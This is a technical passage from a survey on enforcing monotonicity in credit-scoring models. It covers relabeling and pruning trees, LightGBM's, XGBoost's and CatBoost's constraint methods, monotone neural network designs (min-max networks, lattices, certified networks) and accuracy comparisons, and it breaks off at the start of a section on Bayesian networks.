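A developer can first relabel the data, changing as few outcomes as possible to remove all violations. Duivesteijn and Feelders did this for nearest-neighbor classifiers, and Potharst and Feelders suggest it for trees. Relabeling does not guarantee a monotone tree if a standard algorithm then grows it, but it makes the corner method usable. Relabeling seems poorly suited to estimating the risk of default. If there are few inputs and 5% of borrowers default, many defaulters will have better values on every input than someone who repaid. Relabeling could change many of those defaults to repayments and make the estimated risk too low.

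Pruning doesn't need ordered data. Feelders and Pardoel (2003), in *Pruning for Monotone Classification Trees*, start with a finished tree and merge leaves until no violations remain. This always works because merging can continue until one leaf is left, and a tree with a single leaf is monotone. In the loan example, merging leaves C and D into one that approves everyone with a high income removes the violation but misclassifies one of the four training cases. Feelders and Pardoel found that their pruned trees were considerably smaller than standard ones and predicted slightly better.

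The simplest approach is to grow many trees from different random parts of the data and keep those that pass the corner test. In Potharst and Feelders's experiment on house prices, 57 of 100 trees passed. Every tree that passes is monotone, but there is no guarantee that any will pass. The monotone trees had 3.2 leaves on average and the others 7.0. Some of this difference probably comes from the selection, since a tree with three leaves has only three pairs of leaves that could break the rule, while a tree with seven has 21.

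*Theory*, a page in the documentation for the monorulerf software, describes a 2017 method by Bartley, Liu and Reynolds for making random forests monotone. The method trains the forest as usual, then removes leaves that violate the monotonicity constraint. It is fast and makes the forest perfectly monotone in the chosen inputs, but it is less accurate than the same researchers' later methods.

A developer can also ask a language model to build the tree. In *Talking Trees* (2025), researchers told GPT-5 which inputs should raise the prediction and that they would score its trees by

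(*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*),

where *A* is the number of test cases with at least one violation and *B* is the number where the prediction moves in the right direction. With 95 good cases and five bad ones, the score is 0.9. The instruction is a soft constraint, because nothing forces GPT-5 to obey it. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a tree is monotone, since the researchers tried only 100 values of each constrained input per test case. For a single tree, the corner test would settle the question.

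### Trees with slanted splits

An ordinary split tests one input, while an oblique split tests a weighted sum of several, for example whether income plus half of savings exceeds $50,000. One oblique split can replace many ordinary ones, but the leaves are no longer boxes, so the corner test doesn't apply.

*Monotone Oblique Decision Trees* (Al Sadawi and Feelders, 2024) presents the first algorithm that guarantees monotonicity for oblique trees. For each pair of leaves, the algorithm checks whether someone in the leaf with the lower prediction could be at least as good on every input as someone in the leaf with the higher prediction. This means checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which the theorem prover Z3 can do. If there are violations, isotonic regression changes the leaves' predictions as little as possible to put them in order. For example, if a leaf with 30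 people predicts 0.7, a better-placed leaf with 10 people predicts 0.5, and no other leaf is involved, both get the weighted average, 0.65. If two neighboring leaves end up predicting the same class, the algorithm merges them and checks the tree again.

An earlier algorithm by Pei, Hu and Chen (2016) required only that each split be monotone, by ruling out negative weights, which doesn't guarantee that the whole tree is monotone. Each side of a split can later divide into a low and a high part. The high part of the lower side may then contain people who are worse placed than some people in the low part of the upper side. The same can happen with ordinary splits.

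Al Sadawi and Feelders compared the two constraints, separately and together. The table shows accuracy on the test data after training on 100 cases.

| Data set | Non-negative weights only | Isotonic adjustment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bankruptcy | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| Water quality | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Credit cards | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Survival after breast-cancer surgery | 70% | 76% | 76% |

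Only the methods in the last two columns guarantee a monotone tree. On the first three data sets, adjusting the predictions without restricting the weights did no better than predicting the same class for everyone, probably because an unrestricted split can have weights with opposite signs. If the split asks whether income minus half of savings exceeds $30,000, earning more can move an applicant above the threshold and saving more can move them below it. Neither side can then have a higher prediction without violating monotonicity, so the adjustment gives both the same value, which makes the split useless.

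These results are noisy, and the statistical tests on the classification data did not show which pairs of methods differed. But on six data sets with numerical outcomes, isotonic adjustment alone was significantly worse than either alternative after training on 50 cases. It seems better to build a tree from monotone splits and then correct any remaining violations of monotonicity than to rely on correction alone.

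### Why a sum of monotone trees is monotone

In gradient boosting, each leaf contains a number, and a person's score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees:

*f*(*x*) = *c* + *η*[*t*₁(*x*) + *t*₂(*x*) + … + *t*ₘ(*x*)].

The constant *c* is a starting value, and *η* is a positive number, usually small, that limits how much each tree contributes. In credit scoring, an increasing function then turns the total into a probability. If no tree's value falls when income rises, the probability can't fall either, because *η* is positive and the function is increasing.

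Checking the whole model after training would be much harder than checking one tree, because each score combines one leaf from every tree and the number of possible combinations can be enormous. The main libraries therefore impose the constraint on every tree.

This is stricter than necessary, because a sum can be monotone even if some of its parts are not. Suppose one tree adds 0.3 for an income above $50,000, which turns out to be too much. Without constraints, the next tree could subtract 0.1 for the same income, and the total would still rise by 0.2. A monotone tree can't make that correction, because it can only keep or increase the advantage that earlier trees gave to a merit. A small *η* makes overshooting less likely.

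### The midpoint rule

Suppose a model predicts repayment, so its score should never fall as income rises. When the algorithm considers splitting a group by income, it calculates the best value for each side and rejects the split if the lower-income side would get the higher value.

That check alone doesn't prevent violations further down the tree, so many implementations also bound the values of later leaves. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes this bound for LightGBM, a boosting library. After a split on a constrained input, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the two child nodes' values. Later leaves on the lower side can't exceed that midpoint, and those on the upper side can't fall below it.

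For example, a tree splits applicants at an income of $40,000. The value is 0.2 below the cut-off and 0.4 above it, so the split is allowed. The midpoint is 0.3. The algorithm then splits the lower earners by time in their job and the higher earners by the purpose of the loan.

| Applicants | Best value for the data | Value under the midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to $40,000, under five years in job | 0.10 | 0.10 |
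| Income up to $40,000, five years or more in job | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Income above $40,000, car loan | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Income above $40,000, other loan | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the bound, the value for a car loan applicant with six years in their job would fall from 0.35 to 0.25 when their income rose from $39,000 to $41,000. With the bound, it stays at 0.30.

The midpoint rule always prevents such violations, but it also changes harmless values. If the algorithm had never split the higher earners, they would all have kept the value 0.4. Lower earners with a long time in the job could then have kept 0.35, but the rule would still have reduced their value to 0.30.

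### LightGBM's refinements

Auguste and colleagues propose two ways to impose only the necessary limits. The faster one limits each side of a split by the other side's current value instead of by the midpoint. In the example, the values for lower earners could go up to 0.4 and those for higher earners down to 0.2. After each later split, the algorithm goes back up the tree and down the opposite branches, tightening the limits where the new values require it.

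The slower method also tracks which parts of a leaf each limit applies to. Auguste and colleagues illustrate the difference with a group whose true value is 0.7. An early split on the constrained input gives 0.3 on the group's side and 0.6 on the other. The other side then splits on a second input into parts valued at 0.5 and 0.8, and the group is comparable only with the part at 0.8.

| Method | Upper limit for the group | Value it gets |
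|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Faster refinement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slower refinement | 0.8 | 0.7 |

LightGBM's documentation calls the three methods "basic", "intermediate" and "advanced". Basic is the default, although the documentation says it "over-constrains the predictions". The intermediate method may slow training very slightly. Auguste and colleagues estimate that the advanced method can take up to twice as long in extreme cases.

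They also found that it helps to discourage splits on constrained inputs near the top of a tree. Such a split limits every leaf below it, but the algorithm chooses splits only by their immediate benefit. LightGBM therefore has an optional penalty that multiplies the benefit of these splits by a factor that depends on the level of the tree. With a penalty of 2, the factor is effectively 0 at the first two levels, 0.5 at the third and 0.75 at the fourth.

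Auguste and colleagues tested their methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They constrained the prediction to rise with age, education and working hours. Compared with the midpoint rule, their best method reduced the prediction error by up to 1% early in training, but only about 0.1% at the best point in training. The small gain isn't surprising, because a later tree can often add back what an earlier limit took away. In the example above, the next tree could raise the value of the group stuck at 0.45. The test used shallow trees, and Auguste and colleagues expect bigger gains with larger trees.

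### XGBoost and CatBoost

XGBoost also rejects splits that violate the constraint and bounds the values of later leaves. According to the XGBoost documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, constraints can make trees unnecessarily shallow when the library uses its faster training methods. These methods consider only a limited set of cut-offs for each input, and the constraint may rule out all of them. The page suggests letting the algorithm consider more cut-offs.

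Version 3.4.0 of XGBoost added monotonicity constraints for trees whose leaves hold several predictions, such as the chance of repayment after one year and after five. If a split puts one of these predictions in the wrong order, XGBoost gives both sides the same value for it, within the limits set by earlier splits. The two sides can still have different values for the other predictions.

CatBoost, a third library, normally grows symmetric trees, which apply the same split at every node on a given level. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, it adjusts the leaf values after each new tree to keep the whole model monotone. Symmetry makes it easy to see which leaves need to be in order. Suppose a tree splits on whether income exceeds $30,000, whether it exceeds $60,000 and whether the applicant owns a home. Its leaves form a table with a row of three income bands for homeowners and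 another for everyone else, and the values must not fall as income rises within each row. If the homeowners' values were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, an adjustment could change them to 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35.

The libraries' guarantees depend on their settings. LightGBM can fit a small linear model inside each leaf instead of a single value, but it doesn't enforce the constraint on those linear models, so the result may not be monotone. LightGBM can't constrain an input declared as categorical, and CatBoost accepts constraints only on numerical inputs, so to constrain an input such as level of education, a developer has to code the levels as numbers in the right order.

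By default, CatBoost treats a missing number as lower than any other. If the score may only rise with income, an applicant who leaves the income box blank can never score higher than an otherwise identical applicant who reports an income, however low. For an input that counts against people, such as the number of missed payments, the same default favors people whose records are missing.

There is little evidence that any of the three libraries handles constraints best. Across the five credit data sets in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.6% with CatBoost and 0.9% with each of the other two. The gap between CatBoost and XGBoost comes entirely from the German credit data, where the test set had only 300 people and neither library's change in AUC was clearly different from zero.

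## How are neural networks made monotone?

A neural network passes an applicant's inputs through a series of layers, and the last layer produces the score. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. The exact test for single trees compares the corners of leaves, so it doesn't work on a network, which has no leaves. The developer can either design the network so that no choice of weights breaks the constraint, or train an ordinary network and check afterwards whether it is monotone.

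### Non-negative weights

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace the oldest method to 1993. It allows no negative weights and uses only activations that never fall. If a higher value is better on every input, each layer computes

*h* = *σ*(*Wx* + *b*), with every entry of *W* at least zero,

where *x* is what the layer receives, *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants and *σ* is the activation.

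The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose one input rises and the others stay the same. No weighted sum in the first layer can fall, because the input's weights are not negative, and no output of that layer can fall, because the activation function never decreases as its input rises. The second layer's inputs have therefore all risen or stayed the same, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. The score therefore cannot fall.

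For an input that should count against a person, the weights in the first layer must be zero or negative. An unconstrained input can have any weights there. Later layers need non-negative weights because the inputs are already mixed together. To keep a weight non-negative during training, the software usually adjusts a number that can take any value and uses its absolute value, square or exponential as the weight.

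### Why a ReLU network of this kind can't level off

Many modern networks use an activation called ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

Suppose a lender wants a score that rises by one point for each $1,000 of income up to $40,000 and then stays at 40. If *x* is income in thousands of dollars, an ordinary network needs only two units:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 40).

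Above $40,000, the second unit cancels any further rise in the first, but it does this with a weight of −1, which the constraint forbids. If all weights are non-negative, a unit that switches on as income rises stays on and can only make the curve steeper. The curve is therefore convex, meaning that its slope never decreases.

Adding units or layers doesn't help, because feeding one rising convex function into another produces a function that is also rising and convex. The midpoint of a convex curve can't be higher than the average of its two ends. Over incomes from 0 to $80,000, a network less than 10 points off at both ends would score below 10 at zero income and below 50 at $80,000. It would therefore score below 30 at $40,000, where the target is 40. Any such network must miss by at least 10 points somewhere in this range, and a straight line does as well as any of them.

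In a classifier, a final S-shaped function turns the score into a probability, which levels off as it approaches 1. But the score itself, the log-odds, is still convex, so each extra $1,000 would have to add at least as much to it as the last, whereas lenders would usually expect it to add less.

Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that a network with positive weights and S-shaped activations (sigmoids) in its hidden layers can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range as closely as desired, using at most as many hidden layers as inputs. But such a network can be hard to train, because training uses slopes to decide how to change the weights, and a sigmoid is almost flat away from its center. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that non-negative weights make this problem worse, so training can be very slow with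 poor starting values.

### Min-max networks

A design from 1998 needs no activation in its hidden layers. Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, divides simple linear units into groups, takes the highest output in each group and then takes the lowest of those results:

*f*(*x*) = minₖ maxⱼ (*w*ₖⱼ · *x* − *t*ₖⱼ),

where *k* numbers the groups, *j* numbers the units within a group, and the weights *w* are exponentials and therefore positive. Neither a maximum nor a minimum can fall when the numbers it compares rise, so the network is monotone. The maximum bends the curve upward and the minimum makes it level off. The lender's target is simply the minimum of two groups, one containing *x* and the other the constant 40.

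Sill proves that such a network can come as close as desired to any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes, if all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The proof lays a fine grid over the inputs and gives each grid point its own group. The group outputs the function's value at its grid point for everyone who is no better than that point on any input. For anyone who is better by a full grid step on some input, the group's output exceeds the function's maximum, so it doesn't affect the final minimum. The network's score for any person then lies between the function's values at the grid points just below and just above them, and so does the correct score. A finer grid brings those two values closer together, which reduces the network's maximum possible error. The number of groups in this construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the proof doesn't show that a small network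 is enough.

In practice these networks often fit poorly. Only one linear unit determines any given person's score, and training adjusts only that unit. A unit that is never the deciding one for anybody in the training data gets no adjustment and will probably stay useless. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, found that only a small fraction of units were active after training. Igel's remedy replaces the maximum of *n* numbers with

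(1/*β*) ln(exp(*βa*₁) + … + exp(*βa*ₙ)),

and the minimum with the same expression using −*β*. The maximum of 2 and 3 becomes 3.31 if *β* is 1 and almost exactly 3 if *β* is 10. The expression rises with each of the numbers, so the guarantee survives, and now every unit contributes to every score and can learn.

The smooth maximum of *n* values is at most ln(*n*)/*β* above the true maximum, and the smooth minimum is at most the same amount below the true minimum. With Igel's standard size of six groups of six units, a *β* of 100 keeps the smooth network within 0.018 of the original. The smooth network can therefore approximate everything that Sill's design can.

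The smooth version does lose one convenience. In the original, a developer can calculate directly the income at which an applicant reaches a cut-off *L*. If *a*ₖⱼ is what unit *j* of group *k* would output for this applicant at zero income and *w*ₖⱼ is its weight on income, the answer is

maxₖ minⱼ (*L* − *a*ₖⱼ) / *w*ₖⱼ.

A group reaches the cut-off as soon as its first unit does, and the network reaches it when the last group does. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026), which uses these networks for a different purpose, gives this formula and notes that the smooth version has no equivalent formula. With the smooth version, a lender would have to find the income needed to reach the cut-off by trying a few values.

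Igel also shows a way for unconstrained inputs to change how much a constrained input affects the output. A separate ordinary network takes the unconstrained inputs, such as the purpose of the loan, and outputs non-negative weights for the constrained ones. Income can then matter more for a mortgage than for a car loan, but a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

### Lattices

A lattice is a table of scores for a grid of imaginary people, with interpolation for everyone in between. Take two inputs, *x* and *z*, scaled from 0 to 1, and the four corner scores *θ*₀₀, *θ*₁₀, *θ*₀₁ and *θ*₁₁. The score is

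*f*(*x*, *z*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *z*)*θ*₀₀ + *x*(1 − *z*)*θ*₁₀ + (1 − *x*)*zθ*₀₁ + *xzθ*₁₁.

In this invented example, *x* is income and *z* is repayment history:

| | Lowest income | Highest income |
|---|---|---|
| Worst repayment history | 20 | 50 |
| Best repayment history | 40 | 90 |

An applicant with the best history and an income halfway along the scale scores 65. The slope in income is 30 for people with the worst history, 50 for those with the best, and a weighted average of the two for everyone else, so it can't be negative anywhere if neither of those two slopes is negative. To make the constraint hold exactly, the developer therefore only has to keep neighboring entries of the table in order, which is a set of simple inequalities.

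With a fine enough grid, a lattice can approximate any continuous monotone function, because the function's values at the grid points are in order. But the lattice's table has *L*ᵈ entries when each of *d* inputs has *L* grid values, so even two values for each of 20 inputs require more than a million entries.

Developers therefore combine many small lattices, each of which takes only a few inputs. Deep lattice networks stack layers of them and pass inputs through adjustable one-dimensional curves. Every part is monotone, so the whole network is too, but two inputs can interact only if some lattice receives both, directly or through an earlier layer. Runje and Shankaranarayana call this the most widely used approach in practice, but say lattices are rigid and need very many parameters. The hierarchical lattice layer, a later version, needs a table only for the constrained inputs.

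### Integrating a positive function

Another way to get a rising curve is to learn its slope. Tan describes a 2019 design by Wehenkel and Louppe in which a network outputs a strictly positive function *g* and the score is its integral. For one constrained input *x* and unconstrained inputs *u*, this gives

*f*(*x*, *u*) = *c*(*u*) + ∫₀ˣ *g*(*t*, *u*) d*t*.

*c* and *g* can be ordinary networks with weights of any sign, as long as the output of *g* passes through a function such as the exponential to keep it positive. The score then rises strictly with *x*. The design can approximate any smooth increasing curve, because the slope of such a curve is a positive function that an ordinary network can learn.

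With several constrained inputs, the developer can add up one integral for each, but then *g* for one merit can't depend freely on another merit, because raising the second merit could shrink the first integral. Feeding the integrals into another monotone network lets the merits interact.

Computers approximate integrals by evaluating *g* at a limited number of points, which can break the monotonicity guarantee. Suppose the software used only the midpoint, calculating *x* × *g*(*x*/2). If *g* is 1 up to *t* = 1 and then drops quickly to 0.01, the result is 1.9 at *x* = 1.9 but only about 0.02 at *x* = 2.1. Using more points makes such errors smaller, but a developer who needs a hard constraint should check the calculation as well as the formula.

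*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) controls the slope differently. It limits the slope of an ordinary network *g* in each input to between −*λ* and *λ*, then adds *λ* times each constrained input:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *λ*(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₘ).

The slope in each constrained input now lies between 0 and 2*λ*. Such a network can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay within those limits, so it cannot fit steep rises if *λ* is too small. The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this design to classify particle decays.

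### Mixed activations and reversed signs

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep non-negative weights and ReLU but add two activations derived from ReLU. One is ReLU rotated by half a turn, −ReLU(−*z*), which rises to zero and then stays flat. The other combines pieces of both and rises from −1 to 1, staying flat at either end. Each layer uses all three, on different units.

The rotated activation solves the lender's problem with a single unit:

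40 − ReLU(40 − *x*) = min(*x*, 40).

None of the three activations ever decreases, so the layer-by-layer proof still applies. Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that their networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed, bounded range of inputs. Their proof uses only the activation that is flat at both ends, which can imitate a sudden step. The number of layers the proof needs may grow with the number of inputs.

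Sartor and colleagues show that four layers are enough for any number of inputs, and that no activation needs to be flat at both ends. The activations only have to alternate between one that is flat on the left, such as ReLU, and one that is flat on the right, such as ReLU's rotated version. Their proof constructs a network that gives the right score to each person on a list, provided the scores don't violate monotonicity. By the third layer, the network has one unit for each person, which switches on for exactly the people on the list whose score should be at least as high as that person's. The last layer adds up the steps between scores. If three applicants should score 20, 50 and 60, the network starts at 20, adds 30 for the second and third, and adds another 10 for the third. The last layer's weights are not negative because the steps never are.

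Surprisingly, the theorem also implies that constraining all the weights to be zero or negative works better than constraining them to be zero or positive. Two sign reversals in a row cancel out, so a network with an even number of such layers is still monotone. The reversals also rotate every second ReLU, which provides the alternation that the theorem requires. The formula for min(*x*, 40) above is an example, with a weight of −1 before the ReLU and another after it.

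The design that Sartor and colleagues recommend doesn't restrict the weights at all. It splits the weights *W* into a positive part *W*⁺ and a negative part *W*⁻ and computes

*W*⁺*σ*(*x*) + *W*⁻*σ*(−*x*) + *b*.

Both terms rise with *x*, the second because *σ*(−*x*) falls and the weights in front of it are negative. With ReLU, a weight of 2 gives a curve that is flat below zero and rises above it, while a weight of −2 gives one that rises up to zero and is flat above it. The sign of each weight determines which way the curve bends, and training can set either sign.

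### Monotonic Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network replaces the single weight on each connection with a learned curve, and each unit adds up the curves leading into it. A developer can plot every curve to see what each connection contributes. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, make such a network monotone with layers of the form

*F*ⱼ(*x*) = Σᵢ [exp(*v*ᵢⱼ) *φ*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ) + exp(*w*ᵢⱼ) ReLU(*x*ᵢ)] + *b*ⱼ.

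Each *φ* is a smooth curve built from a list of coefficients, and it rises if the coefficients do. The network stores the first coefficient directly. For each later one, it stores a number *ω* and adds exp(*ω*) to the previous coefficient. Stored values of 0, 0 and −1, for example, give the coefficients 0, 1 and 1.37. An exponential is always positive, so the coefficients increase whatever the stored values are. An earlier monotone version, MonoKAN, has this property only for some parameter values and has to correct them during training.

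The main theorem of Krasnov and colleagues concerns networks that summarize each case in a few numbers, so that similar cases end up close together. If an ordinary network does this with *N* numbers, of which *k* are not monotone in the inputs, then some monotone network can separate the same groups with *N* + *k* numbers, which is at most 2*N*. This is possible because any smooth function is the sum of a rising part and a falling part, and a monotone network can store the rising part and the falling part with its sign flipped as separate numbers. The theorem helps in choosing the size of a summary, but a lender that needs a single score can't apply it directly. The older theorem about sigmoids is more relevant to how well a network can approximate a score, since the learned curves can imitate sigmoids.

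### Training first and proving afterwards

An ordinary network can be monotone even if some of its weights are negative, as the two-unit example shows. In 2020 Liu, Han and colleagues, in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, found a way to prove it. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has the form

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

and its slope in input *ℓ* is the sum of *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₗ over the units that are switched on. The task is to find the smallest value this sum can take for any possible applicant. If that value isn't negative, the network is monotone in the input.

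A solver can search for the minimum if each unit has a variable *z* that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Two inequalities tie *z* to the applicant's inputs:

*w* · *x* + *b* ≤ *uz* and *w* · *x* + *b* ≥ *l*(1 − *z*),

where *u* and *l* are the highest and lowest totals that the unit can receive. A positive total forces *z* to be 1, and a negative total forces it to be 0. Problems of this kind, with linear inequalities and some whole-number variables, are called mixed-integer programs.

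In the two-unit example, the slope is *z*₁ − *z*₂. It would be −1 if the second unit were on and the first off, but that would require an income both above $40,000 and below zero. The inequalities exclude this case, so the smallest slope is 0 and the solver certifies the network as monotone even though it has a negative weight.

Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty for negative slopes, then train it again with a heavier penalty if the solver can't prove it monotone. The solver can take impractically long with about a thousand units, so it may stop early and report a lower bound on the slope. If that bound isn't negative, it still proves the network monotone. For deeper networks, they prove monotonicity for each pair of neighboring layers. A network can be monotone even if some of these pairs are not, so they train every pair to be monotone to meet this stricter test.

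The finished model is guaranteed to be monotone, but only within the range of inputs that the solver covered. The guarantee does not extend to an applicant whose income is above that range. Within the range, the method can use the full flexibility of ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking one input at a time can miss violations. They used a penalty to train a network on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, then plotted one defendant's score against each of the four constrained inputs. All four plots looked monotone, but the solver found a violation when several of the inputs changed together. Each plot held the other inputs at the defendant's actual values, so it couldn't reveal a negative slope that appears only after another input has changed.

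### Learning from counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues, also in 2020, used a different kind of solver to look for actual violations. As Runje and Shankaranarayana describe the method, the solver finds a comparable pair that the network puts in the wrong order. The training program adds the pair to the data with corrected target scores and retrains the network. Each round repairs the violations found, but retraining can create others, so monotonicity is not guaranteed until a search finds none.

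The same researchers can also enforce the constraint when the network makes a prediction. One way is to give each applicant the highest score that the network assigns to anyone who has the same unconstrained inputs and is no better placed on the constrained ones. If the network gives 60 points at an income of $40,000 and 55 at $45,000, the applicant with $45,000 gets at least 60. The result is always monotone, because every score that counts toward one applicant's maximum also counts toward the maximum of a better-placed applicant with the same unconstrained inputs. The drawback, as Igel notes, is that the solver has to run for every prediction.

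This method and that of Liu and colleagues both rely on ReLU being piecewise linear. For smooth activations, Liu and colleagues suggest using piecewise linear bounds, which makes the proof harder.

### Soft penalties

Without the proof at the end, a penalty is only a soft constraint. A common version adds to the training error a multiple of

the average of max(0, −∂*f*/∂*x*)² over a set of sampled points.

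The penalty is zero if the slope isn't negative at any sampled point, but the slope can still be negative between those points. For example, the program may find no negative slope at incomes of $20,000 and $30,000 even though the score falls between $24,000 and $26,000. Liu and colleagues draw 1,024 new random points at every training step. Ten thousand steps would check about ten million points, a tiny share of the possible combinations of even ten inputs.

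Many programs measure the penalty only at the training data. This protects typical applicants best but leaves out the unusual combinations of inputs where ordinary models go wrong in Wang and Gupta's examples. Training also balances the penalty against accuracy, so some violations can remain even at those points. Tan found violations in penalty-trained networks for credit histories.

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, argue that existing penalties have no clear standard for what counts as a violation, and propose a straight line as the standard. For each small batch of training cases, their program fits a line with slope *a* to the network's predictions as a function of the constrained input. It then sorts the cases by prediction and compares neighbors. If one case has input *x* and prediction *f*, and the next has *x*′ and *f*′, the violation is

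*v* = max(0, *a*(*x*′ − *x*) − (*f*′ − *f*)).

The program squares these amounts, adds them up and includes them in the training error with an adjustable weight.

DIM has serious weaknesses as a way to enforce monotonicity for individuals. The neighbors are different people who may differ in every other input, so the penalty never tests what happens when one person's income rises and all else stays equal. It can also penalize a monotone curve for not being straight, and it can be zero when the fitted line slopes the wrong way. Suppose three applicants earn $60,000, $50,000 and $40,000 and get predictions of 50, 52 and 54. The fitted line falls by 2 points for each extra $10,000 and matches the predictions exactly, so the penalty is zero although the ranking is the reverse of what the lender wants. Salim and colleagues tested DIM on synthetic data and on predicting the number of taxi-style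 rides in Chicago. It may help reduce overfitting there, but it doesn't let a lender promise applicants that a higher income won't lower their prediction.

### How the monotone designs compare

Sartor and colleagues list the accuracy of monotone designs on several public data sets, two of which concern decisions about people. COMPAS has 13 inputs, four of them constrained, and the loan data have 28, with five constrained.

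| Design | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Loan default |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| Original min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Certified network | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Limited slope plus a linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Three mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Activation chosen by the sign of the weight | 69.5% | 65.4% |

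In a separate comparison, Krasnov and colleagues report 69.6% and 65.5% for their network, and 69.5% and 65.5% for smooth min-max networks.

The differences are too small to show which design is better. On the loan data, the best and worst results in the table differ by half a percentage point. Careful setup may matter more than the choice of design. Liu and colleagues had reported only 67.3% on COMPAS for a network with non-negative weights, two points less than Sartor and colleagues found with the same basic method. Igel also warns that most inputs in such data sets are unconstrained, so the results partly reflect how well each network handles those inputs. The range is wider for diagnosing heart disease, from 75% for the original min-max network to 94% for the design of Sartor and colleagues.

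A developer may therefore do better to choose a method by the kind of guarantee it gives. Most designs built to be monotone are guaranteed to be so at every possible input and after every retraining, while a certified network needs a new proof each time its weights change.

### One curve per input

All these networks are hard to read, even if a lender can promise that they are monotone. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, offer a simpler form for credit scoring, a generalized additive model in which each curve is a small network:

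log-odds of default = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

An input's effect is the same for everyone, so a single plot can show the whole effect. The model is monotone in an input exactly when the curve on that input's plot is monotone, and a reviewer at a bank or a regulator can check this without knowing anything about neural networks.

Training is also simpler, because a fine grid along one curve needs few points, whereas a grid over all combinations of inputs would be too large to use. Chen and Ye penalize negative slopes at evenly spaced points along each curve and increase the penalty until no point has a negative slope. They then treat the constraint as strictly satisfied, which assumes that the curves are smooth. A developer can prove that a curve never falls between grid points if its slope changes by at most *M* per unit of the input, the points are *d* apart, and the slope at every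 point is at least *Md*/2.

Chen and Ye tried the method on the Taiwanese credit-card data. Without constraints, the curve for the most recent repayment status fell once a customer was more than two months behind, so being further behind lowered the predicted risk. With constraints, the curve no longer fell but was almost flat beyond two months. Chen and Ye call this flat stretch "undoubtedly incorrect in practice" and attribute it to misleading data. They noticed it because they could look at the curve. In a network that mixes all its inputs, it is much harder to spot a merit or fault that barely affects the prediction.

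On a second credit data set, every curve already rose, but the model treated a payment 30 to 59 days late as worse than one 60 to 89 days late. Preventing this requires a constraint that compares two inputs, which Chen and Ye also add.

The simple form of an additive model prevents its inputs from interacting. The model can approximate any monotone score that is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, but not a rule under which savings matter only for people with low incomes.

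### Credit histories, transformers and tabular foundation models

Many lenders have a monthly history for each borrower as well as a fixed list of inputs. Tan's network for such histories passes each month's balance through learned rising curves, then updates a running average that gives recent months more weight and a record of the highest level so far. The risk score rises with both. Because every step preserves order, a higher balance in any month can never lower the predicted risk.

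Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are harder to constrain because of attention, the step that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Raising one value can shift weight toward a part with a lower value and so reduce the weighted average. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) constrains only the layers between the attention steps, with the aim of making language models more robust, and the model as a whole isn't monotone. Even a transformer that was fully monotone in its internal numbers could give a résumé a lower score after a qualification was added, because a better résumé doesn't have higher numbers for every word.

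In ordinary use, tabular foundation models have no training step in which a lender could add a constraint or a penalty. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), most of them learn beforehand from large numbers of artificial tables. The lender supplies its past cases and a new applicant's record, and the model makes a prediction without further training. The first version of TabPFN, the best-known family, could handle 1,000 past cases, and the latest can handle a million.

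There seems to be no published method for making a tabular foundation model monotone in an applicant's merits. The closest work is *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026), which uses these models to predict whether an event will have happened by each of several dates. The probability that the event hasn't happened yet can't rise over time, but the models predict each date separately, so the predicted probability sometimes rises. The researchers correct the predictions afterwards, either by clipping any rise or by isotonic regression.

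A lender could use this approach for a single merit, such as income. For each applicant, it would ask the model for a prediction at every income band, with the rest of the file unchanged, and sort the predictions. The corrected score would be monotone in income for everyone, provided the lender used the same past cases each time. Correcting for five constrained inputs with ten values each would take 100,000 predictions per applicant.

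## How are probabilistic models made monotone?

A Bayesian network stores its probabilities in tables, so a developer can see where they are out of order and correct them directly. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a small lending network, income and payment record could both point to the outcome of the loan. This is an invented table for the outcome:

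| Income | Payment record | Default | Late repayment | Repayment on time | Default or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
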